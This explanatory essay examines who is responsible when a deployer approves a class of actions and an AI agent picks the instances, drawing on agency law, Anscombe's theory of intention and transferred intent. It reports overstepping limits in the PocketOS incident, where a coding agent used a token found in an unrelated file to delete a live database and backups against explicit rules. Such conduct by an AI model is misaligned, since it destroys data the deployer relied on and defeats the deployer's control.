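# Responsibility for outcomes when humans approve a class of actions and an AI chooses the instances

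## What it means to approve a class of actions

An AI agent is a software system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out tasks by taking actions such as editing files, sending messages, buying goods or deleting records. Its deployer is the person or organization that puts it to work and decides what it may do. An agent saves little labour if it must wait for the deployer to approve each action, so deployers often approve a class of actions instead, meaning a kind of action specified by a description, such as "refunds under $200". The agent then carries out the instances, each of which is a particular refund to a particular customer on a particular day.

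Institutions approved classes of actions long before software existed. A bank's directors, for example, set a lending policy but do not vote on each loan. *Toward a Science of Intent* (2026), a paper on how people can convey authority to agents, makes the same observation about organizations in general and argues that AI agents need a similar arrangement. But when a loan officer makes a ruinous loan within the policy, the officer chose the borrower and can explain why, whereas there may be no such person when an AI agent makes the choice. The deployer did not choose the harmful act, but it would not have happened without the deployer's approval. Moral philosophy and criminal law both have tools for judging the deployer's position, though neither field developed them with software agents in mind.

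### Three ways of instructing an agent

Delegations differ in how much they leave the delegate to decide. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) treats how fine-grained the objective is and how much freedom the delegate has to pursue it as separate dimensions. The three arrangements that matter most for responsibility are approving each act, approving a class of acts, and setting a goal. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, offers all three.

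Anthropic's *Permission modes* describes a Manual mode in which the agent stops to ask for approval before most actions that edit files, run commands or reach the network. The user sees a specific command, such as one to delete a particular file, and approves or refuses it. If the file later turns out to have mattered, the user did approve its deletion, even if carelessly.

A user who switches to the "acceptEdits" setting approves a class of actions. The agent may then, without asking, create and edit files in the working folder and run a short list of common commands there, including `rm`, which deletes files. Except in some protected locations, which have their own rules, the user has consented to deletions without choosing which files, and may not know what many of them are. Users can also define classes themselves by writing rules that cover every command matching a certain pattern. Anthropic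 points out that the surrounding software, not the model, enforces these rules, so a written instruction to the model can influence what it attempts but cannot change what the software allows.

A person who sets a goal describes a result and leaves the agent to choose the actions. Claude Code's `/goal` command takes a condition, such as an empty queue of reported bugs, and keeps the agent working until the condition is met. After each turn, a second, smaller model reads the conversation and judges whether it has been met. *The Autonomous Execution Convergence* (Vaughan, 2026) records that three rival programming agents (Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex CLI and xAI's Grok Build) gained a command of this name between 11 May and 22 June 2026.

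A goal sets where the work ends, and a class approval sets which steps the agent may take to get there, so the two can operate together. Anthropic explains that setting a goal does not change the permission mode, so an agent in Manual mode still asks before acting while it pursues one. Trouble comes when an agent has both a task to finish and wide access. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026) describes an April 2026 incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental firms. A coding agent ran into a problem with its credentials and chose on its own to use an access token it found in an unrelated file to delete a storage volume that held the company's live database.

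Claude Code's auto mode, a common setting, is harder to classify. A second model reviews actions in place of the user and blocks those that go beyond the request, touch unfamiliar infrastructure or seem to stem from hostile text. The user has approved roughly "whatever the reviewing model takes to be part of what I asked for", rather than particular acts or a class with a fixed boundary. This is still class approval, but a model decides part of the boundary. Auto mode is now the default for interactive terminal sessions, so a user can end up having approved a loose class without choosing to.

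### An example: closing inactive accounts

Suppose a company stores records for its customers and lets an AI agent close accounts that have been inactive for 12 months. The agent closes about 20,000 accounts a year. About 1 closure in 10,000, or roughly two a year, destroys records that the owner still needed, and one of these owners complains.

The company chose the kind of act, closing accounts, but nobody there had heard of this owner when it approved the closures. If it had approved each closure separately, an employee would have seen her name and clicked on it, along with some eighty others that working day. If it had instead set a goal, such as cutting the storage bill by a tenth, closing accounts might have been the agent's idea.

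Twitter came close to a real case of this in 2019, though no AI agent was involved. It announced that it would remove accounts whose owners had not logged in for more than six months. The description was clear and the purpose ordinary, but it also covered the accounts of people who had died, which relatives and friends were still reading. MIT Technology Review spoke to a man who had taken comfort from a dead friend's posts and videos and now feared losing them, with no way to appeal. Twitter had not considered such accounts, and outsiders noticed the problem before the deletions began. Fortune's *Elon Musk announces purge of unused Twitter accounts* (2023) reports that Twitter quickly dropped the plan and called the oversight "a miss on our part".

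They noticed in time, which matters because a deletion may be final. Tomašev and colleagues class deleting a database as an irreversible task that calls for stricter safeguards than, for example, flagging an entry in it. A company that locked dormant accounts but kept the data could fix its two mistakes a year by unlocking the accounts and apologizing, but in the example the records are gone.

### "Every" and "whichever"

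"Let the agent close accounts inactive for 12 months" can mean two things. It may be an order to close every such account, in which case the description and the login records determine which accounts are closed, and the agent only has to find them. Or it may be permission to close whichever inactive accounts seem suitable, perhaps those that look abandoned. The description then only limits which accounts the agent can choose from.

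*Toward a Science of Intent* offers notation that brings out the difference, though the paper uses it for another purpose. It defines a "delegation envelope", the set D of actions that an agent may take on its own:

D = {a ∈ A : σ(a) ∧ ε(a) ∧ π(a) ∧ ι(a)}

A is the set of all actions open to the agent, and an action a falls inside the envelope only if it passes four tests: semantic (σ), evidentiary (ε), procedural (π) and institutional (ι). For an account closure, these might be that the account fits the description, that the login data support this, that the owner received a warning, and that company policy permits the closure. The agent may act inside the envelope, must ask at the boundary, and must refer the matter upward or abstain outside it. Let S be the set of closures that take place. S equals D under an "every" approval, but under a "whichever" approval S is some part of D, and nothing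 the company wrote determines which part. Both approvals can have the same envelope, so checking that each act was permitted will not show which approval was given.

A rough practical test is whether two careful clerks, given only the description and the records, would draw up the same list. They would for "no login for 12 months" but might not for "abandoned", so an order to close every abandoned account leaves some selection to whoever interprets the word. The paper allows for such uncertainty with a second definition, under which an act belongs to the envelope if the probability that it passes all four tests reaches a threshold. That threshold may rise with the severity of the act but never fall. A company could therefore require more certainty before deleting ten years of files than before deleting an empty profile.

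Online shopping is a clear "whichever" case. The Agent Payments Protocol, or AP2, is a technical standard that Google contributed to the FIDO Alliance, an industry body for authentication. AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* distinguishes two modes. In the direct mode, the user sees the finished basket and signs for that exact purchase. In the autonomous mode, the user signs only a set of constraints. The agent later assembles one of the many baskets that might meet them and signs for it with its own key. Nishant Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, writes that such agents "can decide if, when, and how to transact", which is much more than finding the members of a list.

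"Whichever" approvals ask more of the agent, but "every" approvals can be dangerous too. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) argues that organizations can tolerate discretion in human staff because professional judgment, organizational norms and concern for career and reputation hold it in check, and that agents do not inherently have these restraints. Their absence can matter even when the agent is told to act on every instance. A clerk working down a list of dormant accounts may stop at one that plainly belongs to a hospital and ask somebody about it. Tomašev and colleagues describe how people who accept an authority develop a "zone of indifference", a range of instructions they carry out without scrutiny, and say that current AI systems comply with whatever does not trigger a hard rule. In the account-closing case, such a system would close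 all 20,000 accounts without stopping to ask, unless the company had provided for it to do so.

### Degrees of fault and senses of responsibility

Lawyers have standard terms for a person's state of mind toward a harm. The Model Penal Code, a template for American criminal statutes, recognizes four such states, ranked from most to least culpable, according to Open Casebook's *MPC culpability definitions*. The scale is also useful for acts that are not crimes, such as closing a dormant account.

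| Degree of fault | Definition | The company and the lost records |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | The person's conscious aim is to bring about the result. | It wants owners to lose records they need. |
| Knowledge | The person is aware that the result is practically certain to follow. | It does not want the losses but is practically certain that they will occur. |
| Recklessness | The person goes ahead while aware of a substantial risk that he or she is not justified in taking. | It suspects that some dormant accounts hold needed records, has no good reason to run the risk, and proceeds. |
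| Negligence | The person fails to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed or guarded against. | The possibility never crosses anyone's mind, though it should have. |

The Code applies these terms to each element of an offense separately, and the same approach is useful here. The company closed accounts on purpose, but it did not necessarily destroy needed records on purpose. It may have been only negligent about that, or not at fault at all. Much confusion about class approvals comes from assuming that the state of mind that fits one description of an action also fits another.

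"Responsibility" also has several meanings. It can mean blame, the judgment that someone did wrong and was at fault; legal liability, which is exposure to a legal consequence such as punishment or an order to pay compensation; or a duty to explain oneself. The philosopher Antony Duff's *Legal and Moral Responsibility* (2009) calls this duty "answerability" and illustrates it with a damaged car. You come home to find your car dented, and I tell you that I drove into it. You should not blame me yet, because I may have swerved to avoid a child, or my well-maintained steering may have failed. But you can fairly demand an explanation even if it would clear me of blame, and if I shrug and walk off I have wronged you a second time.

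Duff holds that people must morally answer even for harm they cause without fault. The law sometimes goes further and convicts people who were not at fault. Duff cites an English offense of letting polluting matter into controlled waters, which a person can commit without any means of knowing that it was happening. So the owner who lost her records may want the company to explain, to pay, to be blamed, or all three, and it could owe her an explanation, or even money, without deserving blame.

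### Two opposite claims

People tend toward one of two positions on such cases. The first is that approving a class makes every instance the deployer's own doing. Thomas Hobbes gave a classic version of this view in *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, a chapter of *Leviathan* (1651). He argued that those who give a representative authority "without stint" own everything the representative does, and those who set limits own whatever falls within them, "so far forth as is in their commission, but no further". The complaining owner's account had been inactive for 12 months, so closing it fell within the commission. On this view, the company closed it just as surely as if an employee had typed in her name.

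Some software already reflects a similar view. AP2 has merchants check a purchase against the constraints that the user signed, and the specification describes this as verifying that the purchase matches the user's intent. This is a sensible rule for settling payments, but it assumes, without showing, that the user intended any purchase that meets the constraints. A purchase can satisfy every constraint and still appall the user.

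The claim is attractive because it stops deployers from blaming their machines. Air Canada tried to do this after its customer service chatbot gave a passenger wrong information about bereavement fares, arguing that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity". The argument failed, and JD Supra's *California Eliminates the "Autonomous AI" Defense* presents it as the kind of plea that a recent California law rules out. Under California's *Civil Code section 1714.46*, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system may not plead that the system caused the harm autonomously, but may still bring evidence about causation and foreseeability. The law therefore removes one excuse without adopting Hobbes's position, since a deployer can still argue that nobody could have foreseen the harm.

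The opposite claim, that deployers are not at fault for what they never considered, is too broad. The philosopher George Sher named the general idea behind it the "Searchlight View": a person's responsibility reaches only as far as their awareness. The claim draws support from a narrower condition that most accounts of moral responsibility share. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* (2012), we tend to excuse people if they could not have known that their actions would lead to harm. But a person can fail to think of a harm they could have known about. This difference matters for class approval, because the purpose of approving a class is to avoid considering each instance. If not considering an outcome were enough to escape fault, deployers would have an incentive to approve broadly and ask few questions.

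Sher rejects the Searchlight View. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Who Knew?* retells one of his cases, in which a ferry pilot named Julian lets his mind wander to his girlfriend and runs onto rocks that are marked on the chart. Julian was not aware of the danger, but hardly anyone would excuse him. A company that never asks what dormant accounts might contain somewhat resembles Julian, at least now that Twitter's users have made the risk known. The reviewer agrees about Julian but is unsure what the agreement amounts to. We might be asking whether he should keep his pilot's credentials or whether his friends should think less of him, and each sense of "responsible" may require a different degree of awareness. The same doubt applies to both claims about deployers. The first is most plausible when it means that the company must explain the closure to the owner, and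 the second when it means that the company does not deserve blame for it.

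## Working out what was authorized

Hobbes held that people own whatever actions fall within the commission they gave. To apply his rule, or to reject it fairly, one first has to find where the commission ends, but a deployer's approval is often only a line or two of text. Lawyers have long faced this problem in the law of agency, which covers cases where one person (the agent) acts for another (the principal) in dealings with third parties, as when an employee signs for a firm or a broker trades for a client.

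The standard American reference is the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts rely on it, although it is not a statute. Someone judging a disputed act can use its rules to ask first whether the principal actually authorized the act, then, if not, whether the principal led the third party to believe it was authorized, and, failing that, whether the principal approved it afterwards.

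### Reading the instruction

An agent has actual authority when, at the time of acting, the agent reasonably believes, based on something the principal said or did, that the principal wants the act done. An agent who knows that the principal would object therefore lacks authority, even if the principal's wording is loose enough to cover the act. An honest but unreasonable misreading does not create authority either.

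Desai and Riedl (2026), in *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents*, illustrate the test with an example about sending a document by courier. At 3 p.m. you tell your assistant to get a document to an office 250 miles away by 9 the next morning. You say it is urgent and pick up the phone before the assistant can ask anything. The assistant sends it by FedEx for $150, although UPS would have charged $100 and the postal service $75. Desai and Riedl conclude that the assistant probably had authority to choose the most expensive service, because you gave no further direction, the matter was urgent and FedEx is in common use. Wishing afterwards that you had set a limit does not reduce the authority you gave. A principal who leaves a lot to an agent's discretion has to accept reasonable uses of it.

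Lawyers call this implied authority, and it also covers steps that are necessary or incidental to the job. Desai and Riedl cite a case in which a company had authorized an agent to recruit and hire workers for a remote chicken-processing plant. A federal court in Texas held that the agent could also arrange the workers' housing and transport, without which the job could hardly be done.

In an example from OpenAI researchers, a user asks an AI agent to order supplies for a Japanese cheesecake, and the agent buys a ticket to Japan so that the user can get the ingredients. No sensible person would read a request for baking supplies as consent to an international flight, even though the flight serves the stated goal and the user set no price limit. You set no limit for the courier either, but offices routinely accept expenses like an extra $75 to deliver an urgent document. When the principal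 doesn't mention price, the agent therefore has some discretion, but only as much as a reasonable listener would think the principal meant to give.

*Governing AI Agents* (Kolt, 2025) discusses a much vaguer instruction, to make $1 million on a retail web platform within a few months, starting with $100,000. The user does not specify the platform, customers or marketing methods. Under the Restatement, the agent must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and Kolt notes that it may sometimes have to ask.

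An approval, reasonably read, can also cover less than its wording describes. Suppose a fault in the company's login system had locked some customers out for a year. Their accounts would show no login for 12 months, but a clerk who knew about the fault would realize that the company did not want them closed. Under the Restatement, authority can end even if the principal says nothing, when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude that the principal would no longer consent.

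Nothing like this applied to the owner who lost her records. To the company and its agent, hers was one of thousands of dormant accounts. The company had asked the agent to close such accounts, so the closure was authorized.

### Unauthorized acts that still bind the deployer

A principal can be bound by an act they never authorized. Apparent authority exists when a third party reasonably believes that the agent has authority, and the belief can be traced to something the principal said or did. Suppose a shop tells its AI agent to give refunds under $200 but tells customers only that "our assistant can settle your refund". The agent then grants a refund of $350. If the assistant were human, the shop would probably have to pay, because its announcement gave the customer reason to believe in the assistant's authority and mentioned no limit. The result would be different if the customer had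 relied only on the assistant's claim, since agents cannot create authority by claiming to have it.

Desai and Riedl explain why the law protects the customer. If principals could disown their agents' agreements, they would keep the profitable ones and reject the rest, and third parties could never rely on an agent. This is a reason to make the shop pay, but it does not show that the shop approved a $350 refund. Someone deciding how much to blame the shop should treat liability and approval as separate questions.

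Ratification is approval after the fact. A principal who affirms an unauthorized act done on their behalf, either in words or by knowingly keeping the benefit, gives it the same legal effect as prior authorization. The principal must know the material facts and cannot accept part of a transaction while rejecting the rest. Ratification applies to injuries as well as contracts. Kolt notes that the Restatement makes principals liable for an agent's wrongful conduct if they authorized or ratified it.

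Ratification requires knowledge of what was done, which is important when an agent performs thousands of acts. Suppose the company's agent starts closing accounts after 10 months instead of 12. A manager who reads about the change and lets the closures stand has probably ratified them, but initialing a weekly report of 385 closures does not ratify them, because the total doesn't show that any accounts were closed early. Even if the manager ratifies the early closures, the company had not approved them when they took place, though the manager may deserve blame for letting them stand.

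The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted its Model Law on Automated Contracting in 2024 as a template for national legislation on automated systems that form or perform contracts. The model law attributes a system's actions without requiring proof of what the system believed. If the parties have agreed on a procedure for attribution, that procedure applies. Otherwise, the law attributes the action to the person who uses the system to form or perform the contract.

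Under a separate rule in the model law, the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The law professor Jonathan Zittrain has imagined an AI agent ordering a thousand pizzas. If a household's agent did this, the order would count as the household's, but the pizzeria would have good reason to suspect a mistake and probably could not hold the household to it. If the agent ordered six pizzas when the household wanted two, the order would stand, because the pizzeria would have no reason to suspect a mistake.

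The model law's test is what the other party could reasonably know, rather than what the agent could reasonably believe, as in agency law. This test works well when one side wants to enforce a bargain and the other wants to escape it. It does little to help the owner of the lost records, because she does not want to rely on the closure of her account.

### Why one party's act can count as another's

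These rules assume that one party can act through another. In *Proxy Agency*, the philosopher Kirk Ludwig (2017) explains this with status functions, which are jobs that something or someone can do only because the people involved accept that they do them. A piece of paper works as a $20 bill for this reason, and a carved piece of wood as the king in chess. A group's spokesperson has a status function too. Her words count as the group's announcement only because the group authorized her to deliver the message and the audience understands the arrangement.

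A proxy may have considerable freedom. If I give someone power of attorney to invest my money as she thinks best, I buy and sell stocks when she does, although I do not intentionally make those particular trades. Ludwig contrasts this with a court-appointed guardian who manages a child's assets. The guardian acts in the child's name, but we do not say that the child buys or sells anything, because the child never authorized the guardian. For Ludwig, a proxy's act counts as mine because I authorized the proxy, even if I knew nothing about the particular choice.

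Ludwig does not discuss AI, but his account suggests how to treat it. A human proxy accepts the role and exercises their own agency in carrying it out. Whether software can do either is disputed. But an object can have a status function without accepting it, as when a royal seal turns a document into a royal decree. Likewise, if a shop and its customers treat an AI agent's confirmation as the shop's refund, the shop has given a refund. So an AI agent's output can count as the deployer's act even if the agent is not a proxy in Ludwig's full sense.

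Some of an AI agent's actions take effect whether or not anyone accepts them as authorized. If a stranger breaks into a company's computers and erases a customer's files, the files are gone. But if the stranger writes to the customer to end her contract with the company, the contract continues, because the stranger has no authority to end it. Closing an account can involve both ending a contract and deleting files. A court can declare an unauthorized contract void, but ruling that a deletion was unauthorized doesn't restore the file. What an AI agent is technically able to do can therefore matter as much as what it has authority to do.

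### Where the comparison with human agents fails

In law, a person becomes an agent partly by agreeing to act for the principal and under the principal's control. Software cannot agree in this sense. Kolt notes that the Restatement also limits the role to individuals, organizations, governments and other entities that can hold rights and incur obligations. One of its comments describes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them.

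An AI agent has no legal duties that a court could enforce and no money to pay damages. A human agent who exceeds his or her authority may have to honor the deal personally, go without reimbursement, lose pay or even face punitive damages. Kolt doubts that artificial incentives could replace these penalties. An agent programmed to protect its own funds might respond to fines, but its financial interest could then conflict with its user's. Penalties also would not help when an AI agent fails because it cannot do the task well, which is often the case.

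Desai and Riedl agree that software is not a legal agent, but they are more optimistic about controlling it. They use agency law to identify harms and look to technology for ways to avoid them. Much of their case relies on application programming interfaces (APIs), through which one program sends requests to another. In one example, a historian asks an AI agent to acquire references on an obscure theory but forgets to set a maximum price. The agent finds a rare book whose price has been pushed up to $24 million by rival pricing programs and tries to buy it. The card company's system declines the payment because it exceeds her credit limit.

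The check protected the historian, but it did not test whether she had authorized the purchase. If her limit had been $10,000, a $9,000 book could have gone through, even though she might have been just as horrified. In another of Desai and Riedl's examples, a user asks an agent to buy a phonograph for under $450. The agent pays $350, although another seller offers the identical model for $300, because the agent's maker earns a commission from the more expensive seller. The purchase passes the price check, but a human agent who favored a seller in this way would breach the duty of loyalty. Desai and Riedl want developers to train models to meet a similar standard, since spending limits alone cannot enforce it.

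Agency law's method of interpreting instructions is the part of that law that carries over best to AI. One can ask what a reasonable person with the AI agent's instructions and information would have understood the deployer to want. The answer does not depend on whether the software consented to anything or can appear in court. Nor does it depend on what the software believed, which may be impossible to determine; Kolt describes the study of what such systems "know" as an open scientific question.

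### The PocketOS deletion

The PocketOS incident of April 2026 shows how far an AI agent's access can exceed its authority. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described it in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. The coding agent, made by Cursor and running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted the live database and the backups stored with it with a single API request to Railway, the company's hosting provider. Rental firms relied on the software for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking, and Crane wrote that some could not operate without it. Baba Aissa (2026), in *« C'est entièrement la faute de ce type »*, reported that three months of customer data disappeared in nine seconds.

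*PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* reports that the company eventually recovered the data. It also advises caution about the details, some of which came from the agent itself. The agent had written a "confession" listing the safety rules it had broken. A language model can produce a convincing explanation of its behavior whether or not the explanation is true, so the confession is weak evidence of why the agent acted. The company's written rules and the access token's powers are better evidence of what the agent was allowed to do and able to do.

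AI Incident Database's *AI Coding Agent Powered by Claude Opus 4.6 Deletes Production Database* (2026) describes a routine job in the staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. When the agent ran into a credential mismatch, it did not stop to ask for help. Its authority to do the job plausibly included some troubleshooting, such as reading the configuration or retrying a login. But deleting a storage volume with a token from an unrelated file was more like the flight to Japan. The agent may have meant to remove the obstacle, but no reasonable employee would have thought the deletion was part of the job. PocketOS had also given the agent explicit safety rules, as Brinsa reports, and an agent cannot have implied authority to do what the principal has forbidden.

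PocketOS had created the token to add and remove website domains, but Railway also accepted it for deleting volumes, including those in the live system, without asking for confirmation. PocketOS had not realized that the token could do this.

Access is sometimes evidence of authority. A manager who gives a clerk the key to the stockroom implies that the clerk may go in, and a deployer who deliberately lets an agent delete files in a folder implies that the agent may do so. But PocketOS had not given the agent this token for the task. The agent came across it in a file, and finding it there did not give the agent permission to use it.

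Crane would clearly also have refused if the agent had asked, and afterward he protested publicly instead of ratifying the deletion. An owner's later objection does not prove that an act was unauthorized, since your assistant may have had authority to use FedEx even if the bill annoyed you. Authority depends on whether the agent should have foreseen the objection. This agent should have, because hardly any business would want its live database deleted to solve a problem in a test system.

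However, the request may have looked to Railway like a genuine order from PocketOS, because it came with a valid token from the company's account. A human agent with the same token might well have had apparent authority. If the UNCITRAL test for unexpected actions were applied by analogy, the result would depend on whether Railway should have known that PocketOS did not expect the deletion. It arguably should have, since few customers want to erase their live data and backups together.

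Crane blamed Cursor, Railway and an industry that, in his view, markets AI safety faster than it delivers it. Baba Aissa reported that many people online blamed Crane instead. Both sides were partly right, because PocketOS did not authorize the deletion but, as Brinsa points out, the agent never exceeded the access it had been given. Under the Restatement, a principal can be liable for negligence in supervising or controlling an agent even when the agent acts without authority.

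The company that closed the inactive accounts cannot offer Crane's defense, because its agent stayed within any careful reading of the approval and closed an account that matched the company's own description. To avoid blame for the lost records, the company must rely on its state of mind when it approved the closures and on whether it had good reason to take the risk.

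## Testing whether the deployer intended the outcome

The company authorized the closure of the owner's account, but that does not show it intended her to lose records she needed. People can intend an act without intending everything that turns out to be true of it. Philosophers of action have a standard way of separating what a person intended from what else is true of the act, and it works for approvals as well as for acts people carry out themselves.

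### One act, several descriptions

The philosopher G. E. M. Anscombe argued in *Intention* (1957) that an act is intentional only "under a description". The usual example is Oedipus, who in Greek legend struck and killed a man on the road without knowing that the man was his father. The Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Anscombe, Gertrude Elizabeth Margaret* (1998) explains that someone in his position intentionally strikes a person and unintentionally strikes his father in a single action.

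Anscombe found the relevant descriptions by asking "Why?" in the sense that asks for a person's reasons. Speaks (2004), in *A guide to Anscombe's Intention, §§1-31*, distinguishes this from asking for evidence (why do you think the cafeteria has french fries?) and from asking for a cause (why did the lights go out?). People can reject the question if they did not know they were doing what it asks about. Oedipus could have explained why he struck the man on the road, but if asked why he struck his father, he could only have answered that he did not know he was doing so.

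Each answer to "Why?" tends to give a further description of the same act. In Anscombe's example, a man moves his arm up and down because he is pumping water, and he pumps water because he is refilling the house's supply. The water contains poison. If he didn't know this, he would still be poisoning the household, but he would never mention poisoning when he gave his reasons.

The American philosopher Donald Davidson linked descriptions of an act more closely to the reasons for it. His paper "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963) describes a man who flips a switch, turns on the light, illuminates the room and, without knowing it, alerts a prowler. These are four descriptions of one act. Davidson holds that a person's reason for an act consists of a favorable attitude toward acts of a certain kind and a belief that this act is of that kind. The attitude is general, since the man wants the light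 on and many slightly different flicks of the switch would satisfy him.

Davidson at first hoped to explain intentions without treating them as states of mind. Wiseman's *The Intended and Unintended Consequences of Intention* describes how he gave this up because people can intend things they have not yet begun to do. Deployers often have such intentions. The company intended to close inactive accounts from the day it approved the closures, before the agent had closed any.

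Anscombe returned to the subject in "Under a Description" (1979), partly to clear up a misreading. An act that is intentional under one description and unintentional under another is still a single act. Oedipus killed his father, although he did not know the man was his father. Likewise, the company destroyed the owner's records through its agent. Calling the destruction unintentional is a claim about the company's reasons, and the company still did it.

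A deployer also cannot avoid the question of intent by describing the action as narrowly as possible. Wiseman traces *Intention* to Anscombe's public opposition to Oxford giving Harry Truman an honorary degree, and illustrates one reading of the book with a signature on an order to drop a bomb. A signer who says "I only put my name on a piece of paper" is telling the truth but leaving out why he signed. A manager who says "I only changed a setting" also leaves out why: she changed it to let the agent close inactive accounts, and she wanted them closed to cut the storage bill.

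The closure that harmed the owner has at least six true descriptions.

| Description of the closure | Did the company intend it under this description? |
|---|---|
| Closing an account with no login for 12 months | Yes. This is the kind of act it approved. |
| Deleting the data in an inactive account | Yes. Deleting data is how a closure saves storage. |
| Cutting the storage bill | Yes. This was its reason for approving the closures. |
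| Closing this owner's account | It depends on whether the approval meant "every" or "whichever". |
| Destroying records that the owner still needed | No. Her need for them played no part in its reasons. |
| Provoking a complaint | No. |

The second row is a problem for the company. It wanted the space back, so it cannot present the deletion as an accident that accompanied a closure. But it did not intend to delete data that mattered to anyone.

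### Reasoning from the class to the instance

Someone who wants to hold the company fully to its approval might argue as follows:

1. The company intended the closure of accounts inactive for 12 months.
2. This owner's account had been inactive for 12 months.
3. So the company intended the closure of her account.
4. Closing her account destroyed records that she needed.
5. So the company intended to destroy records that she needed.

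The last step of the argument fails however the approval is worded, because a description can be true of an act without being one the person intended. Oedipus intended to strike the man on the road, and that man was his father, but he did not intend to strike his father.

The third line is harder to assess, and the wording of the approval matters. Suppose the agent had skipped her account. If the company had ordered it to close every inactive account, the job would have been incomplete, and a manager who noticed should have told the agent to close hers too. The company therefore intended to close her account, at least as one of the inactive accounts, whether or not anyone had read her name. But if the company had told the agent to close whichever inactive accounts seemed suitable, the job could have been complete without closing hers. In that case, the company intended to close some inactive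 accounts and was willing for hers to be among them, which is weaker than intending to close hers.

Even when the manager approves closing "every" inactive account, she does not intend each closure under every description. Her mother might have a dormant account with the company. The manager intended to close it as an inactive account but not as her mother's account, and she would be startled to see her mother's name in the log.

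Shopping agents show the "whichever" version more clearly. A user signs an authorization to buy football boots in a given size for under $120, and the agent buys a pair made of kangaroo leather, which she finds repugnant. The purchase would pass AP2's check, and she did intend to buy football boots for under $120. But she did not intend to buy kangaroo leather, or to buy that particular pair before the agent picked it.

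The opposite argument is that nobody can intend an act without having that act in mind. On this view, the company did not intend this closure under any description, because nobody there had it in mind.

The first premise is false, or at least too demanding. A householder who puts down rat poison intends to kill rats, although she has never thought about the particular rat that dies. She only needs to have in mind a description that the act fits, such as "killing rats." Likewise, the company asked for closures, so it cannot say it never intended them.

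Anscombe held that people know what they are intentionally doing without observing it. The company finds out about individual closures by reading a log, so on this view it would seem not to have made them intentionally. Speaks discusses a well-known difficulty for the view. A man presses hard to make ten carbon copies at once and cannot tell whether he has succeeded until he looks, but if all ten come out, he made them intentionally. Speaks passes on a repair from the philosopher Kieran Setiya, which requires only that the person be doing something in the belief that he is doing it. The manager meets this weaker condition because she knew that she was approving closures. But Speaks points out that the condition cannot tell us which further results are intentional, since someone who knowingly flips a switch and so alerts a burglar also meets it. To identify those, we have to go back to the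 person's reasons.

The short argument's conclusion is right, in that the company did not intend to destroy records the owner needed, but its explanation is wrong. The company lacked that intention because of its reason for closing accounts, not because it had never heard of her. Suppose it had secretly kept copies, charged $200 to restore a closed account, and approved the closures because it expected desperate owners to pay. It would have known no more about this owner, yet it would have intended losses like hers, because its income would have depended on them.

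### When the AI misclassifies an account

Now suppose the agent misreads a date and closes an active account, whose customer logged in last week. Even an order to close every inactive account does not cover this closure, so the agent did something other than what the company intended.

Anscombe compared an intention to a shopping list. If the basket does not match the list, the shopper changes what is in the basket, whereas a detective recording what the shopper takes would correct his list. Similarly, when the agent closes an active account, the company should reopen it if it still can, and its rule may need no change. In the case of the owner who lost her records, the agent followed the rule correctly. The rule was at fault because the company had used "no login for 12 months" as a stand-in for "no longer wanted", and she still wanted her account.

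A deployer can blur this difference by approving the closure of "any account that the agent judges to be inactive". The mistaken closure then matches the approved wording. But the company relied on the agent's judgment because it expected the agent to find the inactive accounts. The judgment was a means of applying the description, and here it failed. If the company instead adopts the agent's judgment as the standard, as it may do with a vague word like "abandoned", there may be no fact for the agent to get wrong. The company may simply dislike a judgment that it asked for.

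In criminal law, Husak's *Transferred Intent* (1996) distinguishes mistakes, which involve false beliefs, from accidents, in which an act's effects go astray. Husak reports that all jurisdictions convict a gunman of murder if he shoots the man in his sights in the false belief that the man is someone else. The same reasoning doesn't show that a company intended to close an active account that its AI agent mistook for an inactive one, because the gunman chose his victim by aiming at him, while nobody at the company chose the customer. The agent made a mistake, if software can have beliefs, but for the company the closure is more like an accident.

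### Intending a harm to someone or to a particular person

Lawyers have argued for centuries about how closely a person's intention must match the actual victim. The leading old case is Saunders and Archer, which different writers date to 1573, 1576 or 1577. Saunders gave his wife a poisoned apple, intending to kill her. According to *Rex v Saunders and Archer*, she passed it to their daughter, who ate it and died, and the court found Saunders guilty of murder although he had not intended the child to eat it. Archer, who had supplied the poison, was not convicted, and his case is relevant to instigators whose agents pick the wrong victim. The idea that the law moves the intent from the intended victim to the actual one became known as transferred malice, or transferred intent in the United States.

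Husak illustrates the difficulty the doctrine is supposed to solve with a case in which Smith shoots at Black, misses and kills White, a bystander in plain view.

1. Murder is the intentional killing of a human being.
2. Smith is therefore a murderer only if he intentionally killed either Black or White.
3. He did not kill Black.
4. He killed White, but not intentionally.
5. So he is not a murderer.

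Most people refuse to accept the conclusion. Supporters of transferred intent avoid it by treating the fourth line as false. Those Husak calls abolitionists reject the second line and say the law needs no special doctrine. Purists accept the whole argument and would convict Smith of attempting to murder Black and of some lesser homicide, such as manslaughter, against White. German law also rejects the doctrine of transferred intent.

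Husak traces the quarrel between abolitionists and others to an ambiguity in the word "a". Write I for "Smith intends that" and Kx for "Smith kills x". The intent to kill a human being could then mean either of two things:

I(∃x Kx): Smith intends that there be someone whom he kills.

∃x I(Kx): there is someone whom Smith intends to kill.

An intent of the first form is type-oriented, since any person would fulfill it, and an intent of the second is object-specific. A "whichever" approval is type-oriented. The company intends inactive accounts to be closed, but it need not intend to close any particular account.

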